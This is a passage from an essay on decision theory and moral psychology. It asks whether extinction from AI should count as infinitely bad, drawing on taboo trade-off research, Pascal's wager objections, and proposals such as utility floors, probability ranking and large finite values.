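The samples in Baron and Leshner's experiments were small and mostly students, and none of the harms came close to human extinction. But the results suggest asking someone who calls extinction infinitely bad whether they would accept a one in ten million chance of it in return for a cure for cancer. If they would, they think extinction is finitely bad. They may still be right to refuse a 5% chance, just as nearly everyone with a protected value refused the wheat when the chance of harm was one in ten.

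### Anger at people who compare

Some people may call a loss infinite because they think it is shameful to weigh it at all. In *The Psychology of the Unthinkable* (Tetlock, Kristel and colleagues, 2000), 228 people read about Robert, a hospital director who can spend $1,000,000 either on a liver transplant to save Johnny, a five-year-old boy, or on equipment and salaries. In another version, Robert has one liver and must choose between Johnny and a six-year-old boy. Participants' outrage at Robert averaged as follows, on a scale from 1 to 7.

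| Robert's choice | Decides quickly | Decides after long thought |
|---|---|---|
| Saves Johnny rather than the money | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Spends the money on the hospital | 5.1 | 5.7 |
| Saves one of the two boys (average) | 4.4 | 3.2 |

People were angrier with Robert if he thought for a long time before spending money to save Johnny than if he did it at once, even though Johnny lived either way. When Robert had to choose between saving two children, people preferred him to take his time. Tetlock and colleagues call a choice between money and a life a "taboo trade-off" and a choice between two lives a "tragic trade-off".

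This may partly explain why so few people have named an extinction risk they would accept. Anyone who names one has visibly compared everyone's lives with something else, so "none" is a much safer answer. In a footnote, Tetlock and colleagues warn that people's choices may contradict such declarations.

Scientific American's *The Psychology of the Taboo Trade-Off* describes a study in which people judged imaginary deals over Iran's nuclear programme. Those who saw the programme as sacred were angrier about a deal, and supported it less, if it also paid Iran $40 billion. If they had merely wanted a huge sum, the payment would have made the deal slightly more acceptable, and if they had thought the loss infinitely bad, it would have made no difference. They seem to have objected to the exchange itself, and a utility scale can't represent that objection.

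How a trade is described therefore matters a lot. Tetlock (2003), in *Thinking the unthinkable*, reports that people often go along with a taboo trade-off once someone presents it as routine or tragic. Risking everyone's lives for economic growth sounds like the first version of Robert's problem, while Bostrom's comparison with heart surgery, where the risk of death comes with a chance of a longer life, sounds like the second. The comparison may be fair, since AI could save lives. But if somebody refuses the gamble under one description and accepts it under the other, their refusal is poor evidence that they consider extinction infinitely bad.

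### When every option is equally bad

Suppose someone really does give extinction a utility of minus infinity. A 1% risk of extinction then has an expected utility of 0.01 × −∞, which is −∞, and a 50% risk has an expected utility of 0.5 × −∞, which is also −∞. The same holds for any risk above zero, so this person has no reason, on expected utility alone, to prefer a smaller risk to a larger one. Every action has some tiny chance of contributing to a catastrophe, as Häggström argued about going out for lunch, so safety research comes out no better than launching an untested superintelligence tomorrow.

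The philosopher Alan Hájek, following Antony Duff, argues that Pascal's conclusion doesn't follow even if we grant him everything in the table. Suppose you toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Half of an infinite reward is still infinite, so this plan is worth as much as wagering outright. The same is true of a plan to wager for God only if your lottery ticket wins. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that even going out for a hamburger is worth as much, because you might still become a believer some day.

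The objection works a little differently for an infinite loss. If refusing to launch carried no risk, it would have a finite value and would be better than a plan to launch if a lottery ticket wins, which would be worth −∞. But no option is perfectly safe. A campaigner against AI might change her mind in ten years and help to build it, and that remote possibility makes her campaign worth −∞ as well.

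Bradley Monton defends Pascal by pointing out that you can toss the coin again. If it was rational to toss it once, it is rational to toss it again after every tails, so you will eventually get heads and wager for God. By the same reasoning, if a small risk of catastrophe is permissible today because nothing else is any better, it is permissible again tomorrow, and eventually the catastrophe happens.

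It needn't happen if the risk falls quickly enough. In a reply to Monton, Robertson considers rolling a die with 4 sides, then one with 9, then 16 and so on, and wagering for God on a single number. The chance that the number never comes up is

3/4 × 8/9 × 15/16 × … = 1/2.

A civilisation whose yearly risk of extinction fell in the same way would have a 50% chance of surviving for ever. That is obviously better than certain extinction, but the calculation doesn't show this if extinction is given a value of minus infinity.

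Infinite values can also cause problems for people who reject them without being certain. Someone who thinks there is even a one in a billion chance that Pascal is right about heaven has to multiply that chance by infinity. If they also allow some chance of an infinitely bad hell, each of their options is worth ∞ − ∞, which is undefined. Hájek calls this "Pascal's Revenge". Anyone who wants to use expected utility to decide about AI therefore has to rule out infinite outcomes completely or change the theory.

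### Repairs and what they cost

George Schlesinger proposed that when several options have infinite expected value, we should choose by the probability of the infinite outcome. For an infinite loss, that means picking the option that makes it least likely and using other considerations only to break ties. In *Taking Stock of Infinite Value*, Bartha (2007) reaches a similar ranking by replacing infinite utilities with relative ones, so that a 50% chance of an infinite loss can be fifty times as bad as a 1% chance of it.

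We could also give the catastrophe a finite value. One way is to set a minimum score for all outcomes, say −1,000. Another is to set no minimum but give the catastrophe an enormous negative score. Suppose we can accept a 1% risk of catastrophe, accept a 50% risk, or cut the 1% risk to 0.99% by giving up modern medicine, which lowers the score by 5 units whatever else happens.

| Value of the catastrophe | 1% risk | 50% risk | 0.99% risk, no modern medicine | Best option |
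|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minus infinity | −∞ | −∞ | −∞ | All equal |
| Ranked by probability first | Second | Third | First | Give up medicine |
| −1,000 (the floor) | −10 | −500 | −14.9 | Accept the 1% risk |
| −1,000,000 | −10,000 | −500,000 | −9,905 | Give up medicine |

All three repairs imply that a 1% risk is better than a 50% risk, which is the minimum we should require. But if we rank options by the probability of the infinitely bad outcome, we should give up medicine even if that lowers the probability by only one part in a trillion. The problem is worse with two terrible outcomes. Suppose avoiding hell has absolute priority over avoiding extinction, and the chance of hell is two in a billion. Someone who ranks by probability should then choose certain extinction if it lowers that chance to one in a billion. We can avoid this by putting hell and extinction in the same class, but then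 we can no longer say that hell is worse.

A floor of −1,000 on how bad an outcome can be lets us ignore absurdly small risks, since a one in a trillion chance of losing 1,000 units hardly matters. But additional suffering counts for less and less as we approach the floor. If a million years of torture scores −999, a billion years can score no lower than −1,000, so we should prefer a 1% chance of the billion years to a 1.01% chance of the million. A floor may be reasonable for one person, who might be unable to take in more than a certain amount of misery, but it is much harder to defend if the extra suffering falls on other people. Anyone who worries about s-risks because of their scale will reject it.

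An enormous finite number avoids that problem, but somebody has to choose the number. In the example, giving up medicine is right only if the catastrophe is more than 50,000 units bad, and nobody can tell by introspection whether extinction is 40,000 or 60,000 units bad. The larger the number, the more our choices depend on remote possibilities. If the catastrophe is a trillion units bad, a one in a billion chance of it counts as 1,000 units, which is two hundred times as bad as losing modern medicine. We would have to take seriously almost any story about how the world might end, including many with no evidence behind them. In *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*, Hájek and Jackson include extremely low probabilities among the things that cause trouble for Pascal's wager, even with finite utilities.

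Of the three approaches, using a large finite value seems the most workable, because we can at least argue about how large it should be. Ranking by probability keeps more of what people mean by "infinitely bad", but few of them would accept its implications.

### Refusing without an infinite value

People who would never gamble with everyone's lives don't have to consider the outcome infinitely bad. They can follow a rule against taking part, which is how Baron and Spranca understand protected values. Such a rule would explain why someone might resign from an AI company even if a colleague took over the work the next day and the risk stayed the same, much as people refuse to buy shares in a logging company. The rule still needs a minimum probability of catastrophe for an action to count as gambling with everyone's lives. Without one, it would forbid even everyday actions, such as going out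 for lunch, that have a tiny chance of causing a catastrophe.

By the threshold formula, a large enough finite value is reason to refuse any of the risks that AI researchers talk about, so no one needs an infinite value to refuse them. Someone who gives extinction or an s-risk a finite value isn't making a mistake by doing so, and may be more cautious in practice than someone who calls it infinitely bad but rounds small chances down to zero. If critics think this person accepts too much risk, they disagree about how large the finite value should be or how likely the outcome is.
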